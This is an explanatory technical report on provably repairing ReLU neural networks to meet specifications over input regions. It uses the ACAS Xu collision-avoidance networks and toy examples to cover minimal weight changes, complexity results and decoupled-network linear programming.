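# Provable repair of neural networks to satisfy specifications over whole input regions

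## What provable repair is and what it promises

Provable repair is a family of methods for correcting a trained neural network and proving mathematically that the correction holds. The starting point is a network that breaks some rule, such as a collision-avoidance network that recommends the wrong turn in certain encounters. The repair method changes the network, usually by adjusting weights or adding neurons, until it obeys the rule on every input the rule covers. The method is also meant to preserve the network's other behavior. Most of the work concerns fairly small networks built from one simple kind of neuron, because those are the networks that current tools can prove things about.

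### Networks made of straight pieces

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result, z. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). The neuron is on and outputs z if z is positive, and is off and outputs zero if z is negative.

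An input's activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off for that input. While the pattern stays the same, each neuron either copies its sum or outputs zero, so the network computes a single affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which is a polytope (a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities).

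In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) illustrate this with a network that has one input x between −1 and 2, three hidden neurons and one output y. To the left of 0, only the neuron h₁ is on. Between 0 and 1, only h₂ is on, and y = −x. Between 1 and 2, both h₂ and h₃ are on, and y = −x + (x − 1) = −1. The graph has three straight segments that meet at x = 0 and x = 1, and the last is flat. An image classifier has the same structure, with thousands of input dimensions and far more pieces. In theory, a network with m neurons should have on the order of mⁿ linear regions across an n-dimensional polytope.

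### Specifications, verification and repair

A specification is a statement of the form "for all x in A, N(x) is in B", where N is the network, A is a set of inputs and B is the set of outputs allowed on them. For the one-input network, let A be the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 and B the interval from −0.8 to −0.4. The output at x = 0.5 is −0.5, which is allowed, but the output is below −0.8 for every x in A greater than 0.8. Each of these infinitely many inputs is a counterexample.

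Verification settles whether the statement holds and leaves the network alone. Repair changes the network so that the statement holds. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write both tasks as optimization problems, which makes the difference exact. Take a function s that is zero or positive exactly when an output belongs to B. Verification minimizes s(N(x)) over all x in A. If the minimum is not negative, the specification holds; otherwise the minimizing input is a counterexample. A tool that always either finds a counterexample or proves there is none is a verifier, while a falsifier only searches and can miss some. In repair the weights θ become the unknowns:

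minimize J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in A.

Here J is the quantity to minimize, such as the training loss or the distance between new and old weights. The specification is a hard constraint, so repair looks for the lowest J among networks that satisfy it. This is difficult because the problem has one constraint for every point of A. Even checking a single candidate θ is a full verification problem. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

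The toy network is easy to repair by lowering the weight between x and h₂ from 1 to 0.8. The output is then −0.4 at x = 0.5, −0.8 at x = 1 and −0.7 at x = 1.5. Because the graph is straight between those points, these three values are enough to prove that the output stays inside B on the whole interval.

### The ACAS Xu networks and property 8

The standard test case for such methods is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. It was designed around a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 prototype networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe these networks as still the most widely used reference implementation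 in the literature.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Which network runs depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. There are therefore 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. N₂,₉ is the network used when the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds.

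Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that such networks ought to have. Property 8 applies only to N₂,₉ and covers situations where the intruder is behind, between directly astern and 45 degrees to the right of that, and flying within about 6 degrees of the same direction. Both aircraft travel at 600 to 1,200 feet per second and are up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. The network should output either clear of conflict or weak left again, rather than switch to a right turn or a strong one. After about eleven hours of computation, their verifier, Reluplex, found an input in this region for which N₂,₉ violates the property. The lookup table also disagreed with the network on that input, and simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy.

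Not every violation is a fault. Thirty-five networks violated property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from ever having the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues later judged this behavior acceptable because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory. The ten properties also don't cover everything that matters. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the table point by point, the networks matched it on only 57 to 70 percent of the states that call for an avoidance maneuver. A network proven to satisfy property 8 could still disagree with the table in many of those states. Boniol and colleagues propose dropping the networks and compressing the table exactly.

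### How far a specification reaches

The set A can be a finite list of points, a bounded region, or the whole input space. Point repair guarantees correct outputs on a finite list, such as 752 photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Region repair guarantees correct outputs on all of the infinitely many inputs in a region, usually a polytope. One example is the box of property 8. Another is the line from a clean image of a handwritten digit to the same image in heavy fog. Sotoudeh and Thakur require the classifier to keep the same answer at every density of fog along this line.

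A proof of repair may cover only part of the input region. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired N₂,₉ for property 8, but their method needs the network's linear regions, which they could compute only in one or two dimensions. Their proof therefore covers ten flat slices through the five-dimensional box, and they checked the space between the slices only by testing.

Researchers use "global" for two kinds of specification that go further. One kind constrains single inputs across the whole input space. Property 7 of ACAS Xu comes close to this. It requires that the network N₁,₉ never output a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, at any bearing and heading and any distance up to 60,760 feet. Reluplex timed out on it. The other kind constrains all pairs of inputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives the example of monotonicity,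 where raising one input must never raise a certain output. A counterexample is a pair of inputs whose outputs break this rule, since a single run of the network can't violate it.

Robustness shows why one might want a specification with wider reach. A network is locally robust at an input if every nearby input gets the same label. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) points out that this always fails for some inputs right next to a decision boundary, and that local robustness concerns only one chosen input, so it cannot establish how robust the whole network is. Requiring the same label for every close pair of inputs is too strong, because small steps lead from any input to any other, and the network would have to give every input the same label. Workable definitions allow small changes in the scores or make an exception near the boundary. Checking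 them also takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues placed two copies of a network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons, and managed the proof only for small networks.

Some specifications compare pairs of inputs but don't cover the whole input space. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) start with a list of people whom a classifier treats unfairly. For each person, they take the set of all inputs that differ from that person only in sensitive attributes such as gender or age. Their repair guarantees that the classifier makes the same decision for every input in a set, but the guarantee doesn't extend to people outside these sets.

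### Why retraining and fine-tuning give no guarantee

Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove the fault in N₂,₉. Retraining repeats the training procedure with the counterexamples and their correct answers added to the data. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on a smaller set, often little more than the failing inputs. Both use gradient descent to lower the average error over a finite sample. This does not guarantee zero error on any particular input, and the sample does not cover every input in a region. Ma and colleagues note that gradient-based fairness repairs may fail even on the input pairs used to make them.

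If gradient descent fails to find a repair, we can't tell whether none exists or whether another learning rate would have found one. Retraining also needs the original data, which may be private, lost, or owned by a third party.

In the experiment on N₂,₉, Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned the network on points sampled from their ten slices. The original network got 3 of those points wrong, and the fine-tuned one got 181 wrong when they stopped training after 78 minutes. Their own method, which reduces the repair to a linear program (the minimization of a linear objective under linear inequalities), repaired all ten slices in 21 seconds. Fine-tuning, whose settings they chose in a small manual search, did slightly better on 5,466 counterexamples outside the repair set, with 216 still wrong against 290 for the provable repair. But fine-tuning does not guarantee that the specification holds throughout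 each slice. One can add that guarantee by having a verifier check the result and feed new counterexamples back into training, although Boetius and colleagues could not prove that this loop always ends.

### Properties of a repair method

A repair method is sound if every network it returns meets the specification. A method that lowered the toy network's weight to 0.9 and stopped there would be unsound, because the output at x = 1 would be −0.9.

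A method is complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists within the class of changes it allows. Sotoudeh and Thakur change a single layer at a time, in a modified architecture that fixes in advance which neurons are on. For their slices of N₂,₉, the method found a repair in the last layer and proved that no other layer has one, so it is complete within its class. Fu and Li (2021) list the same method as incomplete in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. Presumably they mean a wider class, since their own method adds new neurons and, by their proof, can always correct a faulty input. The two descriptions are compatible, but readers need to know which class each one refers to.

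A minimal repair is the smallest change that meets the specification, measured either in the weights or in the outputs. For the toy network, Sotoudeh and Thakur calculate that the smallest total change to the first layer's weights, with the on/off pattern held fixed, is the reduction of 0.2 described above. In an ordinary network, where the pattern can shift, finding the smallest change is NP-hard even for one layer. The toy network's repair is not minimal when measured in outputs, because it moves the output at x = 2 from −1 to −0.6, a change of 0.4. Raising every output below −0.8 to −0.8 would also meet the specification and would change no output by more than 0.2. Fu and Li argue for measuring the change in outputs because a small change to the weights can have large effects on the function.

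Locality is how well a repair leaves outputs unchanged outside the repaired region. The toy repair has poor locality because the output at x = 2, which is outside the specification's region, changes more than the output at any point inside it. A local repair would return the graph to −1 soon after x = 1.5.

Researchers usually measure two further quantities, drawdown and generalization, on test data rather than proving theorems about them. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs unlike the repaired ones. For example, fine-tuning N₂,₉ caused it to misclassify 650 of 5,466 points that it had previously classified correctly. Drawdown differs from locality because a network's outputs can change without changing its classification. Generalization is the accuracy gained on inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were not in the specification. After Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier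 on 100 lines from clean to foggy images, its accuracy on a test set of foggy digits rose from 19.5 to 65.5 percent. This kind of generalization trades off against locality, because a repair that affected only those 100 lines would not have improved accuracy on other foggy digits.

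## The smallest weight change and how hard it is to find

When the quantity to minimize is the size of the weight change, the repair problem takes the following form, with θ as the trained weights and δ as the change to them:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to N_{θ+δ}(x) ∈ B for every x in A.

Two common measures of the size of δ are the L₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the weights, and the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single weight. The difficulty of finding the smallest δ depends on which weights may change and on whether A is a finite list of points or a whole region.

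### Changing only the output layer

Most networks end in a linear layer, which has no activation function. Such a network computes N(x) = W h(x), where h(x) is the vector of values in the last hidden layer and W is the matrix of output weights. If a repair changes only W, then h(x) stays the same, so each output is a linear function of the unknown weights with known coefficients. If B is a polytope, each point in A gives a few linear inequalities, and linear programming can find the smallest change.

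*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. On the input (3, 4), the hidden neurons have the values 0 and 2, and the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network predicts the second label. Suppose the first label is correct. The first hidden neuron has the value 0, so changing the weights leaving it has no effect on this input. The second hidden neuron is connected to the outputs by weights of −1 and 1. If these weights change by a and b, the first output is at least as large as the second when 2(−1 + a) ≥ 2(1 + b), which simplifies to a − b ≥ 2. The smallest such change in the L∞ norm is a = 1 and b = −1, which has size 1. It makes both outputs 0, a tie, so in practice one also requires a small margin.

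A linear program can represent both norms with extra variables, as Sotoudeh and Thakur note. Goldberger and colleagues instead treated the L₁ version as nonlinear because of its absolute values, and used a slower solver for it. The problem is harder when B is a union of polytopes. For example, Property 8 of ACAS Xu accepts either of two advisories, so each point involves a choice between them, and n points can produce as many as 2ⁿ linear programs.

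### Changing a hidden weight

The smallest change is harder to find for hidden weights, and a single neuron illustrates why. Take f(x) = ReLU(wx − 1) with w = 1, and require f(0.5) to be at least 0.5. The neuron's sum is initially −0.5, so its output is 0. Raising w has no effect on the output until w = 2. After that, the output is 0.5w − 1, which reaches 0.5 at w = 3. The minimal repair is therefore a change of 2, but gradient descent cannot find it from w = 1 because the gradient there is zero.

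An exact solver has to split the problem into two cases. If the neuron is off, the output is 0 and the demand is not met. If it is on, the constraints are 0.5w − 1 ≥ 0 and 0.5w − 1 ≥ 0.5, and a linear program returns w = 3.

Now add a second neuron, g(x) = ReLU(vx − 1) with v = 1, and require f(0.5) + g(0.5) to be at least 0.5. The weights (w, v) = (3, −5) and (−5, 3) both satisfy this requirement, but at their midpoint, (−1, −1), both neurons output 0 and it fails. The set of acceptable weights is therefore not convex, so no single linear program can describe it. The smallest repair also now depends on the norm. In the L₁ norm, it raises one weight to 3 and leaves the other unchanged, for a total change of 2. In the L∞ norm, it raises both to 2.5, so neither changes by more than 1.5.

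Each neuron whose sum can change doubles the number of cases once for every point. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so repairing its first layer on three points involves up to 2⁹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Most of these are impossible, and good solvers rule out large groups of them at once, but they aren't guaranteed to rule out enough.

Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the difficulty to a hidden weight helping to determine both the value a neuron outputs and the inputs for which the neuron is active. They avoid it by using a decoupled network, which has a separate copy of the weights for each effect.

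### Using a verifier to search over weights

Goldberger and colleagues kept the ordinary architecture and used a verifier to handle the case splitting. A verifier normally searches for an input to a network with fixed weights, but they fixed the input and had the verifier search over the weights of one layer.

The reversal works because all the layers before the chosen one produce the same values as before. The sums in the chosen layer are therefore affine functions of the weight changes. Goldberger and colleagues build a second network that takes the weight changes as its inputs, computes these sums in its first layer, and then continues with the original network's later layers. In their example, let w₁ to w₄ be the changes to the first layer's weights. On the input (3, 4) the hidden neurons become

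ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

The verifier then runs an ordinary query on this second network to check whether the first score can be at least as high as the second when every wᵢ is between −r and r. If so, it returns the weight changes. If not, no repair of that size exists in this layer. A binary search over r then finds the minimum r to within any desired tolerance.

Here the minimum is r = 2/7, or about 0.29, compared with 1 for the output layer. That change switches off the second hidden neuron and leaves both scores at zero. If we also ask for a margin of 0.1, the first hidden neuron has to turn on, and the minimum rises to about 0.72. A slightly stricter specification can require a much larger weight change when it forces a neuron to switch.

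For several faulty inputs, the construction uses one copy of the second network per input, and all the copies share the same weight changes. If the verifier is sound and complete, the method is also sound and complete for changes to one layer on a finite list of points. However, each added point makes the verification problem larger, and the running time can grow exponentially with the problem's size.

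### Experiments with watermarks and ACAS Xu

In the first experiment, Goldberger and colleagues calculated how much a network's output layer has to change before a watermark stops working. A watermark is a secret input that a vendor has trained the network to label unexpectedly, so that the vendor can later recognize a copy of the network. Mathematically, this is point repair with the specification "any label but the current one". Their network had 150 hidden neurons and 100 watermarks, and it classified handwritten digits with 97 percent accuracy.

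Removing a single watermark took an average L∞ change of 0.34 and lowered accuracy to 87 percent on average. The L∞ norm counts only the largest change, so once one weight has moved by 0.34, all the others can move by as much without increasing the norm. In the plotted example, the L∞ repair altered almost all of the 1,500 output weights, while the L₁ repair of the same watermark altered only one. Accuracy after the L₁ repairs averaged 94 percent over all 100 watermarks, but was 56 percent after the worst repair. Removing all the watermarks at once with an L∞ repair lowered accuracy to 5 percent, which is worse than guessing.

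Watermarks are unusual faults because the vendor trains the network to retain them. Still, these repairs were provably the smallest in the output layer, up to the solver's tolerance, and one of them could lower accuracy by ten or even forty points. This supports Fu and Li's argument for measuring the change in outputs instead of the change in weights.

In the second experiment, Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair an ACAS Xu network that had a known violation, this time over a whole region. They found the smallest change to the output layer that corrected the known counterexamples, then verified the changed network on the full region. If verification found a new counterexample, they added it to the list and repeated the process. If this loop ends, the result is the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the specification on the region, because any such change must also correct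 the listed counterexamples.

They stopped it unfinished after several days, during the verification that followed the third modification. Each modification changed one or two weights by only about 0.002 or 0.003.

Sotoudeh and Thakur later wrote that this method could "repair only 3 points even after running for a few days", while theirs handled more than 150,000 points on the same network in under thirty seconds. The speed difference is real, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Goldberger and colleagues were trying to prove the property on the full five-dimensional region when they gave up, and the proof by Sotoudeh and Thakur covers only their ten slices. The limit of three points probably comes more from the time needed to verify a region than from finding the smallest weight change, which takes fairly little compute for an output layer.

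### Changing several layers at once

The smallest change to one layer need not be the smallest change overall. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) shows this with a small network that mislabels one input. The smallest single-layer repair has an L₁ size of 2.21. A two-layer repair has a size of 2.11, because lowering an early weight from 0.01 to 0 removes a signal that a later layer multiplies by a thousand.

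The verifier trick does not work when two layers can change. The new weights of the second layer multiply values that depend on the new weights of the first, so the constraints contain products of unknowns. Refaeli and Katz avoid these products by cutting the network in two at a hidden layer. Their tool, 3M-DNN, picks new values for the neurons at the cut. It then solves one single-layer problem to make the first half produce those values and another to make the second half turn them into the right label. The tool repeats this with other values until time runs out, and keeps the repair with the smallest weight change. Every repair it returns is correct on the listed points, but may not be the smallest possible because there are infinitely many values to try.

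Modifying a second layer hardly helped in practice. Refaeli and Katz ran 2,000 one-image repairs on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons. The average L∞ change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and the average accuracy after repair was 93.97 and 93.94 percent, respectively. The single-layer search usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and was limited to 1,000 seconds. A single trial with three layers ran for an hour and found a change of 0.25. These figures partly reflect a coarse search, so we can't infer from them how much smaller the true multi-layer minimum would be.

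### One layer and finitely many points: NP-complete

Goldberger and colleagues translate repair into verification, which shows that single-layer point repair is no harder than verification. They describe verification, rather than repair, as NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Researchers often call minimal repair NP-complete too, but proving that repair is hard requires a translation in the other direction, from verification to repair.

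In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) constructs a ReLU network from a logical formula with m clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies all m clauses is NP-complete. The network has one input per logical variable, and when every input is zero or one, its output is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding any other input to zeros and ones never lowers the output, so the output can reach m only if the formula is satisfiable.

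We can add a new layer in front of this network, with one input that always equals 1 and one adjustable weight for each logical variable. By changing these weights, we can give Wurm's network any combination of nonnegative inputs. We can therefore repair the new layer to raise the final output to m exactly when the formula is satisfiable. So it is NP-hard to decide whether a repair exists, let alone find the smallest one, even for a single faulty input and a single layer.

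In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in Katz and colleagues' original proof that verification is NP-complete, both in the argument that the problem is in NP and in the argument that it is NP-hard. They corrected both and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

### All layers and finitely many points: the existential theory of the reals

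If every weight may change, point repair resembles training. The exact training problem is to decide, given an architecture, a list of data points with target outputs, and an error limit γ, whether some choice of weights and biases keeps the total error at or below γ. With γ = 0, this is the problem of deciding whether a point repair exists when each point has one allowed output and the change may be of any size.

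*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, or ∃ℝ, which means it is as hard as any other problem in that class. The standard problem in ∃ℝ is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger.

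Their proof relied on architectures with deliberately missing connections, which one could call contrived. But Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that the problem is also ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs, even when γ = 0. With one output instead of two, the problem is only NP-complete.

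The step beyond NP matters in practice because there are excellent general-purpose solvers for NP-complete problems but none for ∃ℝ. For a single layer, a solver can guess which neurons are on and then solve a linear program. With several layers, each guess leaves a system of polynomial constraints to solve. Bertschinger and colleagues construct cases where all the data are whole numbers but only irrational weights fit them exactly, so a solver can't simply try candidate values. For activation functions such as the sigmoid, which polynomials can't express, the compendium *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that the problem may be undecidable.

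Wurm traces the extra difficulty to multiplying unknown weights by unknown values, which is enough to make the problem hard even without ReLUs. In networks where each neuron passes on its sum unchanged and the weights vary only within very narrow ranges, deciding whether some choice of weights and input produces a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete. With fixed weights, checking the same networks takes only polynomial time.

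These results have limited bearing on everyday repair because they concern the worst case and exact target outputs, whereas a specification usually allows a range of outputs. Whether training to within a small error is equally hard is an open question. If a network with one hidden layer has more hidden neurons than there are points to correct, and no two points require different outputs for the same input, then some set of weights fits them all. For a large network with a few known faults, the hard part is keeping the change small.

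### Whole regions: one change for all inputs

Region repair requires one set of weights that works for every input in the region, so the question has the form "there exist weights such that for all inputs the output is allowed". Wurm, in a preprint of September 2026, states it as a decision problem. An instance has an architecture with its current weights, an input set A and an output set B defined by linear inequalities, a set W of permitted weights, and a number k. The question is whether W contains weights that differ from the current ones in at most k places and give an output in B for every x in A. The size of the repair is the number of changed weights, although W can also limit how far each weight moves.

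If the changed weights must come from a finite grid, Wurm proves that the problem lies in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate. Deciding whether a specification has a counterexample is in NP, which has a single "there exists", because one can check a counterexample by running the network. Proving that no counterexample exists takes a single "for all", which puts it in co-NP. Σ₂ᵖ has a "there exists" followed by a "for all". In repair, the "there exists" covers the choice of new weights, and the "for all" is a full verification of the network with those weights.

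If the weights can be any real numbers in W, the constraints again contain products of weights, and Wurm places the problem in ∃∀ℝ. This class has the same pattern of quantifiers, but over real numbers and polynomial constraints, and it lies one level above ∃ℝ. A tool that searches over continuous weights and then rounds them therefore switches from this problem to the one with rounded weights.

Both results are upper limits on the difficulty. Wurm conjectures that repair is complete for the two classes, meaning as hard as any problem in them. For the grid version, two lower limits are easy to prove. With k = 0 no weight may change, so repair amounts to verifying the current network, which is co-NP-complete. If A contains a single point, repair is NP-hard by the formula construction above. The difficulty lies between these limits and Σ₂ᵖ.

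Other hardness results from 2026 are about related problems. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) is about choosing an architecture rather than correcting a trained network. Wurm's theorem on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave on any input that carries them, is closer to repair. Deciding whether a network has such a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the trigger's values come from a finite set. No method can always decide this with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. If Wurm's conjecture about repair on a grid is right, the same limit applies to every repair method that works by repeatedly calling a verifier.

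## Linear programming with separate activation and value weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled network uses one set of weights to determine which neurons are active and another to compute their values. The repair changes only the value weights, so no neuron switches on or off. This removes the case splitting that makes hidden layers hard to repair, so a single linear program can find the smallest change to one layer in polynomial time.

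This does not contradict the proof that single-layer repair is NP-hard. That proof is about ordinary ReLU networks, whose neurons may switch on or off during the repair. In a decoupled network, every neuron keeps the on/off pattern it had before the repair, so the linear program solves an easier problem.

### The two effects of a hidden weight

The one-input network from the beginning of the report computes

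N(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

where the three terms come from h₁, h₂ and h₃. Suppose the weight from x to h₃ rises from 1 to 2, so that the last term becomes ReLU(2x − 1). To the right of x = 1, the slope of the graph changes from 0 to 1. But h₃ now turns on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the border between two linear regions has moved as well. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double effect "coupling".

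Coupling makes the output at a fixed input a nonlinear function of the weight. At x = 0.75, for example, while the weight is below 4/3, h₃ stays off and the output remains −0.75. Above 4/3, the output rises by 0.75 for each unit added to the weight. A linear program cannot represent this bend, and a deep network has many such bends.

### A network with two channels

A decoupled network runs two copies of the original network side by side. One copy, the activation channel, works like any ReLU network. The other, the value channel, receives the same input, but each of its neurons outputs its weighted sum unchanged if the matching neuron in the activation channel is on, and zero if that neuron is off. The sign of the value neuron's own sum has no effect, so it can output a negative number, which an ordinary ReLU never does. The value channel's output is the output of the whole network.

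If the weight from x to h₃ rises to 2 in the value channel only, the border stays at x = 1. The output is still −x to the left of the border, and it is −x + (2x − 1) = x − 1 to the right.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove three theorems about this architecture. First, if both channels have the original weights, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original, so a repair can start from a copy of it. Second, changing the value weights does not move the borders, because they depend only on the activation channel. Third, for any fixed input, the output is a linear function of the weights of any one value layer, plus a constant.

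The last theorem makes linear programming possible, and its proof is short. The sums in the changed layer are linear in its weights, as in the construction of Goldberger and colleagues. Every later layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then keeps each result or sets it to zero according to a fixed pattern, which is also linear.

For a change Δ to one value layer, the theorem gives the exact formula

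N′(x) = N(x) + J_x Δ,

where J_x is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight in the layer. Gradient descent uses the same derivatives, but in an ordinary network the formula holds only for small changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur work through the case of two ReLU neurons with weights (1, 2) and (3, −4) and the input (1, 2). Their sums are 5 and −5, so the outputs are 5 and 0. If the four weights change by Δ₁ to Δ₄, the formula predicts outputs of 5 + Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ and 0. The prediction fails once Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ falls below −5 or Δ₃ + 2Δ₄ rises above 5, because a neuron switches. In the value channel nothing switches, and the formula is exact for changes of any size.

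The construction also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Each value neuron then applies the tangent to the tanh curve at its counterpart's sum. The output is still linear in the weights of any one value layer, so point repair does not require a ReLU network.

### Point repair as a linear program

Suppose the outputs allowed at a point x form a polytope, written as C_x y ≤ d_x. Substituting the formula for the repaired output and moving the known terms to the right gives

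C_x J_x Δ ≤ d_x − C_x N(x).

Everything here except Δ is known before the repair begins. The algorithm takes a network, a layer and a list of points. It copies the weights into two channels, computes N(x) and J_x for each point, and collects the inequalities. A solver finds the Δ with the smallest L₁ or L∞ norm that satisfies them all, and the algorithm adds it to the value layer. The linear program has one unknown for each weight in the layer and one row for each inequality at each point. If it has no solution, no change to that value layer can make the network meet the specification.

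In the example given by Sotoudeh and Thakur, the one-input network has to satisfy two demands. Its output at x = 0.5, now −0.5, must lie between −1 and −0.8, and its output at x = 1.5, now −1, must lie between −0.2 and 0. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x to the three hidden neurons, and Δ₄ the change to the bias of h₃. Only h₂ is on at x = 0.5, while h₂ and h₃ are both on at x = 1.5, so

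N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The requirement at 0.5 limits Δ₂ to between 0.6 and 1. Even Δ₂ = 0.6 lowers the output at 1.5 to −1.9, so the changes to h₃ have to raise it by 1.7. Increasing the weight of h₃ raises this output 1.5 times as much as an equal increase in its bias, because the weight is multiplied by the input of 1.5. The smallest repair in the L₁ norm is therefore Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133, with the other two changes at zero. In the L∞ norm, the best solution raises the weight and bias of h₃ by 0.68 each.

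### The repaired function can jump

The L₁ repair puts both outputs exactly on the edge of what the specification allows, at −0.8 and −0.2. However, the repaired output jumps at x = 1, between the two points. To the left of x = 1 it is −1.6x, which falls to −1.6 at the border. To the right it is 0.533x − 1, which starts at about −0.467. The original network's output was −1 on both sides of the border and never went below −1 between x = −1 and x = 2.

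An ordinary ReLU network cannot jump like this, because each neuron switches where its sum is zero and so contributes nothing at that point, whether it counts as on or off. In the decoupled network, h₃ switches at x = 1, where the sum in the activation channel is zero but the sum in the value channel is 2.133 − 1 = 1.133, and all of that enters the output at once. In a controller or a collision-avoidance system, two almost identical situations on either side of such a border could receive quite different scores.

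Copying the new weights into an ordinary network would remove the jump but undo the repair. The neuron h₃ would turn on at about x = 0.47, and the output at x = 0.5 would be −0.733, which is not allowed. In an ordinary network, the smallest L₁ change to the same four weights that works is 1.9, with Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1, compared with 1.733 in the decoupled one. When Sotoudeh and Thakur call a repair provably minimal, they mean minimal among changes to one value layer, and an ordinary network may need a larger change.

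Sometimes, also, only the ordinary network has a repair. In the previous section, an ordinary repair raised the output of the neuron ReLU(wx − 1) at x = 0.5 from 0 to 0.5 by changing w from 1 to 3. In the decoupled version, the neuron stays off at x = 0.5, so its output is zero for every value weight and the linear program has no solution. A proof that a layer has no repair therefore rules out only repairs that leave every neuron in its present state. Wide layers usually have enough active neurons that this limit doesn't matter for short lists of points. When Sotoudeh and Thakur corrected a photograph classifier on up to 400 images, each of the ten layers they tried had a repair.

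### From points to regions

Region repair must correct infinitely many inputs, but in a decoupled ReLU network it is enough to correct a finite number of them. Within one linear region the repaired network is affine, so it maps a polytope to a polytope whose corners are images of the original corners. If B is also a polytope, the whole image lies in B whenever the images of the corners do. The algorithm therefore divides the specified polytope into the network's linear regions and lists the corners of every piece, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. It then runs point repair on this list.

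The argument depends on the borders staying in place. In an ordinary network, changing a hidden weight would move them, and the corners computed before the repair would no longer be corners after it. The activation function must also be piecewise linear, so this reduction does not extend to tanh networks.

Take the specification from the beginning of the report, which requires the output to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 divides this interval into two pieces with two ends each, which gives four constraints:

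| Key point | Constraint |
|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | −0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.4 |
| x = 1, from the left | −0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ ≤ −0.4 |
| x = 1, from the right | −0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4 |
| x = 1.5 | −0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4 |

The constraint at 0.5 requires Δ₂ to be at least −0.2, and the one at x = 1 from the left requires it to be at most −0.2, so Δ₂ must equal −0.2. The other two constraints then hold without further changes, so the smallest repair lowers the weight from x to h₂ to 0.8. This repair happens not to create a jump, and an ordinary network with the same weights would compute the same function.

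The point x = 1 has to appear twice because the repaired network may have a different value on each side. Adding Δ₃ = 2 and Δ₄ = −3 to the solution would satisfy the other three constraints, but the output just to the right of x = 1 would be about −1.8. An extended version of the paper omits Δ₃ + Δ₄ from the right-hand constraint, which would allow this faulty repair. The published version includes them, and the smallest repair is the same in both versions.

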